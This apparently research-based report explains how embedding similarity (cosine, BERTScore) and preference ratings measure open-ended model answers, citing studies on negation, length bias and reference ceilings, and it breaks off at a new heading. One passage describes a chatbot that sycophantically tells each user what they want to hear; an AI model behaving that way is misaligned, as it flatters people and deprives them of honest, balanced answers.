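# Embedding similarity and human preference ratings as measures of open-ended language model answers

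## What is being measured when a question has many good answers?

An open-ended question has many acceptable answers, as with "Tell me a joke" or "What should the town do with the old school?" Survey researchers use the term more broadly. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition that includes every question without a list of response options, so "What is the capital of France?" would also count. Evaluators of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have the most trouble with questions that have many acceptable answers, because these have no answer key.

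Evaluators often use one of two measures for open-ended answers. The first is embedding similarity, in which a program turns each text into a list of numbers and the evaluator checks how close the model's answer is to answers that people wrote. The second is the preference rating, in which people score an answer or choose between two. Each produces a number, but an evaluator could measure several different things about an answer to an open-ended question.

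### A model's answers are draws from a distribution

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, as *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (2024) describes, the model assigns a probability to the possible next tokens and samples one of them. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

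A language model may give a different answer when asked the same question again. For each question, the model therefore has an answer distribution, which is the probability of each possible answer. This distribution depends on the model, its settings and the exact wording of the question. A low temperature setting favors the most likely tokens, and raising it gives unlikely tokens a greater chance. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same answer every time. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, cites a study of 829 programming problems that found this for ChatGPT's code.

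In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree in one word, eight times each, and *oak* made up 95% of the pooled answers. When the models were asked to name a virtue, their answers varied much more, and the most common, *honesty*, made up only 23%. These distributions describe the models as a group rather than any single model, but they show how much the spread of answers can differ between questions. An evaluator who asked each question once and got *oak* and *honesty* could not detect that difference.

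Parikh could count one-word replies by exact matching, but longer texts can give the same answer in different words. "Build flats there" and "Turn it into housing", for example, are the same answer for most purposes. Anyone who wants the distribution of answers therefore has to decide first which texts count as the same. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee et al., 2025) treats two texts as different only if a person who had seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Under that rule, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same.

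Most evaluators don't address this problem. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two machine-learning conferences and found that over 90% judged a model on a single output or on its best one. Ortin uses invented results for three models that write code to show how a single run can mislead. On a single run, one model solves 66% of the problems and the other two solve about 42%. Over 100 runs, the first model averages 33% and the other two average 53% and 54%.

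Ortin recommends repeating the run and reporting how much the scores vary. This is sound advice for code, which either passes its tests or fails them. It is useful but insufficient for open-ended questions, because variation in scores doesn't measure variation in answers. A model that told one joke a hundred times would get similar scores to one that told a hundred equally funny jokes.

### The people on the other side of the comparison

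A group of people also has an answer distribution. The reference population is the group whose answers the model should represent, and a reference answer is a person's answer that the evaluator compares with the model's. Each person normally answers a survey once, so survey answers vary between people, while a model's answers vary between repeated runs of the same program.

Who belongs to the group matters a good deal. For part of NoveltyBench, the researchers wrote the human answers themselves, eight to a question. They all worked or studied at one institution, so they expected their answers to vary less than those of people in general. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that anyone who claims to represent human disagreement has to state whose answers define success. They add that the human percentages are also estimates, with their own sampling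 error.

A small invented case makes the rest easier to follow. A town has closed a school and asks its residents what to do with the site. Of those who reply, 60% write "housing" and 40% write "a park". (Real residents would also suggest a clinic, a youth center and somewhere to park, but two answers are enough.) The residents are the reference population, and what they wrote are the reference answers. The town then puts the same question to three models, many times each:

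- Model A answers "housing" every time.
- Model B answers "housing" in 60% of its runs and "a park" in 40%.
- Model C proposes a blend every time, some housing with a park beside it.

### Quality, closeness and variety

None of the three models gives a foolish answer, and for some purposes that is all an evaluator needs to know. Quality is how accurate, useful or well written a single answer is, so a planner could find Model A's proposal workable without knowing what the model would write on the next run.

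Closeness to people's answers is different from quality, though the two are easily confused. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, 2026) compares machine-written continuations of a text with human ones, but treats closeness and quality separately because many different continuations can suit the same opening. In the town example, a proposal to turn the school into a clinic might be better than anything the residents thought of, but it would still be far from every reference answer. If the site flooded every spring, "housing" would be a poor answer but still close to most of the reference answers.

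An evaluator may also want to know whether the model's variety matches the population's, which is a property of a whole set of answers. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) illustrates this with uses for a rope. Four people suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing the rope as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The model's answers cover three of the four human answers, missing the belt, and two of the model's three answers fall within the range of what people said. To judge whether such a result is good, Yang and colleagues draw a second group of human answers, as large as the model's set, and check how much of the first group it covers. They need this comparison because one sample of people does not fully cover another either.

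Researchers who want to measure whether a model's answers vary as people's do can end up measuring how close each answer is to a single human answer. In *PHORECAST* (2025), a study of responses to public health outreach, the researchers hope that model outputs will be distributed like people's answers, and do not expect a model to reproduce a participant's own answer. But the free-text score in their main results compares each model answer with the one that a single participant gave, and further measures of distribution are in the supplementary material. Ma and colleagues argue that an evaluation of simulated opinion has to test the match with the human distribution as well as the similarity of individual responses.

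Researchers distinguished quality from variety before ChatGPT. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which human answers are spread evenly over a set of sentences, and a judge who knows what people write has to say whether each sentence came from a person or a model. The judge does no better than chance against a model that imitates people perfectly. The same is true against a model that always returns one sentence from the set, because a person could well have written that sentence and the judge can't see what the model leaves out.

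Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks don't need variety. Model A may suit a resident who wants one workable proposal, but a council that used it in place of a survey would conclude that everyone in town agreed.

### Three senses of diversity

"Diversity" is ambiguous. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can reflect disagreement among people, and a model can succeed at one while failing at the others.

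A model can put several views into a single answer. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable at a given time. The ideal answer sets out every reasonable position. A position is reasonable if some evidence supports it without settling the matter, or if a substantial part of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which positions qualify, and a poor choice produces false balance. Model C comes closest to Overton pluralism but arguably falls short, because a plan for housing beside a park is a third view that no resident wrote. An answer that conveyed the residents' own views would report that some want housing and others want a park.

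A model can also show steerable pluralism, which means changing its answer to fit the person or outlook it represents. Wu and Bodhwani use a question about car-free streets, with the condition that access for people with limited mobility comes first, and test whether the answer follows that priority. A change in the answer is weak evidence on its own, since the model may have fallen back on a stereotype of the group. Models A and C fail because their answers never change. Model B might pass or fail, because the split in its answers when it isn't representing anyone doesn't show what it would write on behalf of a resident who wants open space.

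Variety across repeated answers is the remaining sense, distributional pluralism. A model has it, relative to a reference population, if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is:

P(answer | question, model) ≈ P(answer | question, population)

Only Model B meets this definition. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) separates coverage, the ability to produce the whole range of valid answers, from the ability to produce them at the right rates. Coverage is the weaker requirement. A model that wrote "housing" in 95% of runs and "a park" in 5% would cover both of the town's answers but misreport how common each one is there.

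Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to matching a population. A model that copies how often people hold each opinion will also copy common harmful opinions. It is unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should match, and for many open-ended questions nobody has collected the frequencies. Matching the whole population can also hide errors about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates gets both badly wrong but still reproduces the overall 50%.

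*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) objects altogether to the emphasis on sets of answers. A user sees one response at a time, so a chatbot that agrees with everyone will reproduce the population's variety in aggregate without showing anyone a view other than their own. In the town example, it would answer "housing" to people who want housing and "a park" to people who want a park, and the totals would still be 60 and 40. This objection is about how useful a matching distribution is to users, and the definition still stands. But it gives evaluators a practical reason to ask the question without hinting at a preferred answer, since otherwise they may be measuring the chatbot's tendency to agree with users.

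An evaluator asking whether a model captures the variety of human answers should use the distributional sense of diversity, which compares the variety in a set of answers with the variety in the reference population. More diversity in this sense is not always better. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, a varied set of answers may leave out the ones people support, and a model should mostly give the same answer where a population largely agrees.

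### Why evaluators use two measures

Evaluators pair embedding similarity with preference surveys because similarity is easy to compute and surveys capture human judgment. Once people have written reference answers, a computer can score any number of new answers against them. Ratings judge the answer itself, but they take people's time. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) had three specialist physicians rate the accuracy of 175 answers to 25 questions, for a total of 525 ratings. They then tested four automatic similarity scores as a substitute. The best was BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the words in two texts. Its rank correlation with the physicians' scores was about 0.41, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. Their reference answers came from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, because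 expert-written ones would have taken too long, so the result is weaker evidence about closeness to human text. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) describes the same trade-off for long answers generally, with reference-based scores being easy to apply but tracking human preferences poorly. This disagreement is a reason to collect both measures.

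## How does embedding similarity score an answer against human answers?

An encoder is a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. An evaluator runs the encoder on the model's answer and on one or more reference answers written by people, then measures how closely the embeddings point in the same direction. The resulting score is simple to compute but harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on the encoder, on how the evaluator combines the references, and on how much people's own answers resemble one another.

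### From a text to one number

A popular encoder for this job is all-mpnet-base-v2. Like a language model, it first splits the text into tokens. It then computes a list of numbers for each token that reflects the surrounding words, so "park" gets different numbers in "a park with trees" and "nowhere to park". In the next step, called pooling, the encoder averages the token lists into a single list of 768 numbers for the whole text, according to the *all-mpnet-base-v2* page on Replicate, a company that hosts AI models.

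The developers trained this encoder on a billion sentence pairs to place the two halves of a real pair closer together than mismatched sentences. Two texts therefore get similar embeddings if they are related in the way those pairs were, but they may still disagree. The developers meant the encoder for sentences and short paragraphs. According to Hugging Face's *all mpnet base v2* page, it cuts off text after 384 word pieces by default, so the score for a long answer covers only its opening.

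The last step is to compare two embeddings, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

Suppose an encoder used three numbers instead of 768, and a model answered the question about the old school with "Build flats". If the encoder assigns (3, 1, 1) to "build" and (1, 1, 3) to "flats", pooling gives (2, 1, 2). A resident wrote "housing", which has the embedding (1, 2, 2). The products of the matching numbers add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and both embeddings have a Euclidean length of 3, so the cosine similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. Another resident wrote "a park", with the embedding (2, 2, −1), which also has length 3. The products add up to 4, so the similarity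 is 4/9, or 0.44.

Cosine similarity can run from −1 to 1. It depends only on direction, so doubling every number in an embedding would leave it unchanged.

### BERTScore compares token by token

Pooling hides which part of an answer matched which part of the reference. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) instead pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities of those pairs. It came closest to the physicians' ratings in the rare-disease study.

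Take the reference "build housing" and the model's answer "build cheap flats", with these invented similarities between tokens:

| | build | cheap | flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **build** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **housing** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The two occurrences of "build" score 0.9 rather than 1 because each token's numbers depend on its neighbors. The method then produces three scores:

- Recall starts from the reference. The best match for "build" is 0.9 and the best match for "housing" is 0.8, so recall is 0.85.
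- Precision starts from the model's answer. The best matches are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, so precision is 0.73.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.79.

Recall falls when the model leaves out something the person wrote, and precision falls when the model adds something. In the example, "cheap" lowers precision and has no effect on recall. Comparing whole-answer embeddings produces only one number, so an evaluator can't tell an omission from an addition.

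The choice of recall, precision or F1 can matter a great deal. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues tested BERTScore on twelve image-captioning systems and compared its scores with how often people judged a system's captions at least as good as human ones. The correlation was 0.89 for recall, 0.32 for F1 and −0.11 for precision. For machine translation, they recommend F1. They also offer a version that gives rare words more weight. This clearly helped with captions, but it helped only sometimes, and slightly, with translations.

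Both of those tasks are more constrained than an open-ended question, since every good translation of a sentence has to convey the same meaning. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, warn that a few references can't cover the range of possible outputs in open-ended tasks. BERTScore's good record with translation is therefore weak evidence that it will work on survey answers.

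Some direct evidence indicates that finer matching helps with open-ended answers. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate 90 pairs of chatbot answers for similarity in meaning. Similarity scores from whole-answer embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.42 with those ratings, compared with 0.61 when the same encoder matched the answers sentence by sentence. Ninety pairs is a small sample, but the gap suggests that a single embedding per answer misses some differences in content that people notice.

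### One reference or many

With several reference answers, the evaluator has to combine the comparisons somehow, and the method can decide which answer wins. Suppose the town has ten replies, six with the "housing" embedding from above and four with the "a park" embedding. One model answers "Build flats" and another answers "a park", exactly as the residents put it. There are at least three ways to score them:

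| Model's answer | Mean over references | Closest reference | Pooled references |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Build flats" | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| "a park" | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The first column averages the ten similarities. For "Build flats" that is 0.6 × 0.89 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.71. This is the reference similarity, and it puts "Build flats" ahead because more residents wanted housing. (What that does to a model that gives the majority answer every time is a subject for later.)

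The second column keeps only the best match, as BERTScore does with multiple references, and this puts "a park" ahead. Under this rule, an unusual answer that only one resident gave can score as well as the most popular one. Adding a reference can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a score against five references isn't comparable to a score against fifty.

For the third column, the evaluator averages the ten reference embeddings into one, (1.4, 2, 0.8), and computes a single cosine for each answer. The ranking matches the first column, but the scores are higher because averaging cancels out much of the disagreement between residents before the comparison.

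An evaluator may also compare each answer with the answer of one named person. This suits a model meant to predict what that person would write, but it is a much harsher test than comparison with a pool. If the model writes "a park" on behalf of a resident who wants housing, it scores 0.44, even though 40% of the town would have written the same thing.

### What a score of 0.75 means

A raw score of 0.75 could be very good or worse than chance. To tell which, an evaluator needs to know the score an uninformative answer would get (the floor) and the best score anyone could reasonably expect (the ceiling).

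The simplest floor comes from unrelated texts. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues built a million pairs of random sentences from the web for each language and encoder, and averaged the pairs' BERTScores to get a baseline b. They then offer a rescaled score:

rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

The software's documentation, PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, gives an example in which rescaling changes a raw F1 of 0.959 to 0.759. Solving for b shows that two random sentences score about 0.83 with the default English encoder, so a raw score of 0.75 would be worse than random. The same pair of files can score 0.96 or 0.76 depending on whether rescaling is on, which is a good reason to follow the documentation's advice and publish the settings with the score.

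The average similarity of random pairs is very different with other encoders. Qiu and colleagues compared whole answers with a newer encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and random pairs averaged about 0.11, so a score of 0.75 would be far above chance. But answers to the same prompt from two different models averaged 0.82, so 0.75 would be a little low for such a pair.

Scoring above a floor of unrelated texts therefore shows only that an answer is on topic. A stricter test is to compare the score with how similar people's answers to the same question are to one another. In the town example, two residents' answers have an average similarity of 0.70. "Build flats" has a mean similarity of 0.71 to the residents' answers, so it is about as close to them as they are to one another.

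A similarity score is easy to misread if we don't know how similar human answers are to each other. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) compares one human reviewer's answers to 44 questions with those of four language models. The average similarity was 0.50, which the paper describes as weak alignment. That may be right, but with only one reviewer, we can't tell whether a second reviewer's answers would have been any closer to the first's.

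The similarity between different people's answers to the same question can serve as either a floor or a ceiling for a model's score, depending on what the model is for. If the model is supposed to predict one person's answer, the similarity between that person's answer and a stranger's is the floor, because the stranger knew nothing about that person. The ceiling would be something like the similarity between the same person's answers on different days. If the model only has to answer as a typical member of the population would, the similarity between two people's answers is a natural ceiling. A model can exceed it, though, because a very typical answer can be closer to everyone's answers than those answers are to each other.

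When answers are pooled before they are compared, the ceiling must also be computed from pooled answers. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, did this with word analogies such as "*beggar* is to *poverty* as *child* is to what?" For each of 846 analogies, they averaged the embeddings of people's answers, weighting each word by how often people gave it, and did the same for each of six models. To get a ceiling, they randomly split the human answers into two halves and compared the halves, repeating this 1,000 times. The average similarity between halves was 0.90. The models' similarity to people ranged from 0.78 to 0.83, reliably below the ceiling for every model.

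The split-half figure of 0.90 shows that there was still a gap between 0.83 and the similarity between groups of people. Without that comparison, 0.83 might have looked like near-perfect agreement. However, 0.90 should not be used as the ceiling for a study that compares individual answers, because pooling raises the similarity between groups of people, just as it raised the scores in the town example.

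With both ends fixed, an evaluator can report where a score lies between them:

position = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Qiu and colleagues use an equivalent formula to measure how similar different models' answers are. Their floor is 0.11, the similarity between random pairs, and their ceiling is 0.90, the similarity between two answers by the same model to the same prompt. The similarity between different models is 0.82, which is 91% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. To compare models with people, the evaluator would need to set the ceiling using human answers.

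### PHORECAST: predicting one person's reaction

*PHORECAST* collected reactions to 37 public health posters from 1,095 adults in the United States in January 2025. Each participant saw five posters, rated their own emotions and concern, and typed every thought that came to mind. Participants also reported their demographics and completed a personality questionnaire.

The researchers gave two models a poster together with parts of a participant's profile and asked for that participant's reaction. The models were Google's Gemma 3 12B and Meta's Llama 3.2 11B, both of which can read images. Using all-mpnet-base-v2, the researchers then measured the similarity between the model's text and what the participant had actually typed. They tested each model before and after training it on the data:

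| Group | Gemma before | Gemma after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Men | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Women | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Aged 45–54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Muslim | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Asian | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The researchers conclude that Asian participants remain hard to imitate, but note that the study has few of them. The score for this group is based on only 14 samples, so it may not represent Asian Americans in general. Gemma's overall score of 0.37 after training also looks odd. Men scored 0.34 and women 0.33, and together they make up more than 99% of the listed samples, so the overall score should be close to those figures unless it comes from a different sample.

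The larger problem is that the free-text scores have no baseline or upper limit to compare them with. A score of 0.34 could mean that the model predicts a participant's reaction about as well as another participant's reaction would, or much worse. The researchers could find out from the existing data by scoring each participant's text against other people's reactions to the same poster, since each person reacted to five posters and each poster drew about 150 reactions on average. A trained model that beat this baseline would have learned something about individuals. The baseline would also help interpret the subgroup scores, because any model will score low on a group whose members write very different things.

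*PHORECAST* has two more measures, because a score against one person's answer can't test whether the model's answers match the distribution of human answers, which the researchers wanted. The first measures the distance between the embeddings of all the human answers and those of the model's answers by comparing their centers and spreads, and a lower distance is better. Between an early stage of training and the end, it fell from 1.02 to 0.67 for Llama and from 1.04 to 0.74 for Gemma.

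The second measure tests whether the model can match a response to its writer. The researchers take two participants and check whether the model assigns a response a higher probability when given the writer's profile than when given the other participant's. After training, Llama was right 51.7% of the time and Gemma 51.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results suggest that training made the models' answers more like the participants' answers in general but barely improved the models' ability to tell one participant from another. Before training, Llama opened with some version of "I'm not sure" in 80% of cases, and dropping that opening could have raised its similarity to almost anyone's reaction. The similarity scores alone would not have shown whether the improvement was general or specific to each participant.

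### Polypersona: seven models within 0.02

A narrow range of scores can be just as hard to interpret. *Polypersona* (Dash, Karri and colleagues, 2025) trained seven fairly small language models to answer surveys in character. Its dataset has 3,568 answers to 82 questions from 433 personas (short descriptions of imaginary people). The reference answers are simulated, so the scores measure closeness to other synthetic text and can't show whether the models answer as people do.

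Six of the seven models had a BERTScore F1 above 0.88. The best, Phi-2, scored 0.891 and the worst, Qwen1.5 MoE, scored 0.870. These scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't name the encoder or state whether they are rescaled. If they are raw scores from the default English encoder, random sentences would score about 0.83, and rescaling would give the models a range of about 0.23 to 0.35. Their order would be the same, but their scores would no longer look excellent or nearly identical.

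Other measures in the study separate the models more clearly than BERTScore does. On a score for how well the number of sentences matched the reference, Qwen1.5 MoE got 0.825 and every other model got at least 0.895. The researchers describe Qwen1.5 MoE's structural scores as significantly worse. Its BERTScore was only 0.011 below the next model's, a gap most readers would ignore.

At the top of the table, Phi-2 scores 0.891 and TinyLlama, the model the researchers present as their own, scores 0.890. The test set has only about 360 answers, a tenth of the data. Without a margin of error, a difference of 0.001 is not a reason to prefer either model.

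Dash and colleagues take the scores above 0.88 as a sign that the models stay in character. To support that, they would need to know how answers written for the wrong persona score. They could test this by shuffling the personas, so that an answer written for a nurse is compared with the reference for a retired farmer on the same question. If the shuffled answers also scored 0.88, the high scores would come from the question and the writing style, with no measurable effect from the personas.

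## When does embedding similarity mislead?

An answer can score as highly similar to a reference because both address the same question in a similar style, even if they share little content. It can even score high when it means the opposite of the reference. A good answer can also score low because none of the reference writers gave a similar one.

### Opposite answers can outscore paraphrases

Negation causes the clearest errors, because adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but leaves almost all its words in place. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". People rated the paraphrase 0.96 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight of nine encoders gave the negation a higher similarity score than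 the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. One encoder gave the negation 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

Cao then repeated the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs that people had already rated for equivalence. For pairs rated nearly equivalent (0.8 to 1), the encoders on average scored the paraphrase as more similar than the negation 77% of the time. For pairs rated only roughly equivalent (0.6 to 0.8), they scored the negation as more similar 52% of the time. The encoders therefore respond to negation about as much as they do to a missing detail.

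The same problem occurs with opinions. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write two new versions of each of a set of statements from platforms for public debate. One version reversed the opinion but kept the wording, and the other expressed the same opinion in different words. For a statement that began "It should be legal. Religion has no place in politics", an encoder scored the reversed version as more similar to the original (0.87) than the reworded one (0.82).

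There were 875 of these hard cases. The researchers also tested the encoders on ordinary statements, where the encoder had to place a statement that a participant liked closer to the participant's own text than one the participant liked less. Guessing would be right half the time on either test:

| Encoder | Correct on ordinary statements | Correct on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65% | 48% |
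| e5-large-v2 | 60% | 27% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 58% | 8% |
| BGE-large | 59% | 6% |

The third row shows the encoder that *PHORECAST* used to score reactions to health posters. The hard cases overstate how often it would be wrong on real survey answers, because a resident who opposes housing rarely repeats a supporter's sentence with "not" added. The ordinary statements are closer to real answers, and on those the encoders did only somewhat better than guessing.

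A small change affects embedding similarity even less in a long text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two versions of a long sentence about grant funding that differ by two words and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one version raised the similarity to 0.98.

Embedding similarity can also miss differences in quantity. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, paired questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the number, 20% or 5%. Across 13 encoders, the right answer was closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test is demanding because the encoder has to represent that 20 is more than 15 as well as that 20 and 5 differ. But an evaluator who asks residents how much their town should spend would need an encoder that represents quantities at least that well.

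Some newer encoders accept an instruction along with the text, so an evaluator could try asking one to measure agreement. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested this by instructing three encoders to find arguments for or against a claim. With the best one, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but took the wrong side.

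### Why topic outweighs opinion

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, explain such errors by splitting an embedding into two parts. One part, c, holds what the evaluator wants to measure, such as the writer's opinion. The other part, z, holds everything else, including topic and style. The cosine similarity of texts i and j is then:

cos(i, j) = (c_i · c_j + z_i · z_j) / (√(|c_i|² + |z_i|²) × √(|c_j|² + |z_j|²))

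When z is much longer than c, the z terms make up most of the numerator and the denominator. A high score then shows little more than that the two texts are on the same topic.

Suppose an encoder assigns three numbers to each answer about the old school. The first is the writer's opinion on housing, and the other two hold topic and wording:

| Answer | Embedding | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
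| Reference: "We should build housing there" | (1, 4, 8) | 1.00 |
| "We should not build housing there" | (−1, 4, 8) | 79/81 = 0.98 |
| "Flats would suit the old school site" | (1, 8, 4) | 65/81 = 0.80 |

All three embeddings have length 9. The opposite opinion lowers the numerator by only 2, from 81 to 79, while the new wording lowers it by 16. If opinion made up more of the embedding, the ranking would change. With a reference of (7, 4, 4), an opposite answer of (−7, 4, 4) would score −0.21 and a reworded answer of (7, 4, −4) would score 0.60.

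When two answers are exact opposites in opinion and identical in everything else, the formula reduces to:

cos = 1 − 2s

Here s is the share of the embedding's squared length that comes from opinion. If the statement about religion and its reversal fit this description, their similarity of 0.87 would mean that s was about 6.5%.

Real embeddings have no part labeled as opinion. Li and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions about how texts arise, an encoder that learns only from the statistics of text can mix opinion and topic in any proportion and fit the text equally well, so nothing in its training requires it to keep them separate. Encoders such as all-mpnet-base-v2 also learn from matched pairs of texts, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them. But those pairs show which texts are related, and two texts that disagree about housing are related.

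Li and colleagues argue that larger models would not solve the problem, because even a perfect encoder would preserve the topic along with the opinion, and cosine similarity over the whole embedding would still combine them.

Their own example shows how hard it can be to tell whether an embedding score measures the intended concept or just the topic. They used embeddings to score short online comments for gratitude, then checked how much of the variation in that score other features could explain. Topic features explained 78%, while length and punctuation explained only 2%. Some of that 78% may reflect gratitude itself, because the topic features come from the words in the comments, and the word "thanks" is the plainest sign of gratitude. Adding the embedding score to the other features also slightly improved predictions of people's gratitude labels. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential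 papers that measure social concepts in text and found that none had fully ruled out such alternative explanations, a check known as discriminant validity.

Topic errors can go unnoticed because people who agree often use similar words. Blair and colleagues sorted statements by their similarity to a participant's own text, and participants approved of the most similar fifth 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar fifth. The hard cases suggest that shared wording explains much of this gap, but an evaluator who saw only the gap could conclude that the encoder measures agreement.

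### Length can decide the ranking

Length can distort comparisons between models, though how much depends on the score. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, had five small open models answer 11,528 questions from AskReddit, a forum for questions that invite opinions and stories. They compared each answer with the replies that people had posted. For BERTScore they kept the best match among the replies, and for cosine similarity they averaged over all of them:

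| Model | Mean words per answer | BERTScore precision | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 0.867 | 0.288 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 0.864 | 0.290 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 0.852 | 0.286 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 0.848 | 0.287 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 0.848 | 0.292 |

BERTScore precision ranks the models by answer length, with the shortest answers scoring highest. A short answer has less room for the additions that lower precision. Adjusting for word count reduced the largest gap between two models from 0.63 to 0.09 standard deviations.

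The adjustment may also remove some real differences. The human replies averaged 19 words, so a model that answers briefly may resemble them more in a way some evaluators care about. Even so, the unadjusted ranking is not a ranking of content.

Cosine similarity shows no such pattern with length. It clearly separated real answers from answers to other questions, which averaged 0.05, but it put all five models within 0.006 of one another. Either the score can't detect differences between these models or the models are about equally good. Krishnappa and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and the ratings from their three language model judges also showed only small differences.

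### Separating meaning from wording

The comparisons by Cao and by Blair and colleagues share a weakness because they change meaning and wording together. They set a sentence with the opposite meaning and similar wording against one that agrees with the original but is worded differently. An encoder might fail because it holds no information about meaning, or because the difference in wording outweighs the information it holds.

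Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, varied the two separately. Each original sentence has four variants, which the school example can illustrate with "Build housing on the school site":

| | Similar words | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| **Same meaning** | "Build housing on the old school site" | "Turn that land into flats" |
| **Opposite meaning** | "Build no housing on the school site" | "Keep homes off that land" |

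Frias measured overlap in wording as the number of words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two. In the natural pattern, a reversal scored about 0.72 and a full rewording about 0.06. The audit covered two tasks, one about whether two hypotheses differ and one about whether a constraint survives rewriting. It used ten originals per task and 80 pairs in total. Frias ran the pairs through nine encoder configurations, some of which shared an encoder but used different settings.

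The audit reports its results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen same-meaning pair gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen opposite-meaning pair. Suppose two same-meaning pairs score 0.9 and 0.7, and two opposite-meaning pairs score 0.8 and 0.6. The same-meaning pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and always scoring opposite-meaning pairs higher gives 0.

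When Frias compared similarly worded opposites with differently worded agreements, as the earlier studies did, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, and at most 0.04 in the rest. With wording held constant, the same encoders scored between 0.44 and 0.815, with a median of about 0.73 on each task. Most of them therefore carry information about meaning, and the 6% and 8% on the hard cases are not evidence that they carry none.

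The best encoders did even better on the hardest direct comparison, between a complete reversal of the original and a paraphrase that shared just as many words with it. BGE and mxbai, the two strongest, scored between 0.79 and 0.90 across both tasks. The choice of encoder matters a great deal, since the weakest configuration did no better than guessing.

A score that ranks pairs fairly well can still misclassify many answers at a fixed threshold. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models, includes a grader that by default accepts an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.8. On Frias's pairs, this grader accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder. Its acceptance rate for right answers was only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points higher.

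No single threshold suits both similarly worded and differently worded pairs, because their best thresholds differed by a median of 0.26.

This is a small audit by one author. Each cell of the design has ten pairs per task, and most results for individual cells are too uncertain to rule out guessing. A language model wrote the pairs as short technical and clinical statements, and a single annotator labeled them. The gap between the two ways of comparing is large enough to take seriously, but the acceptance rates may be quite different for survey answers.

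### A good answer that nobody else gave

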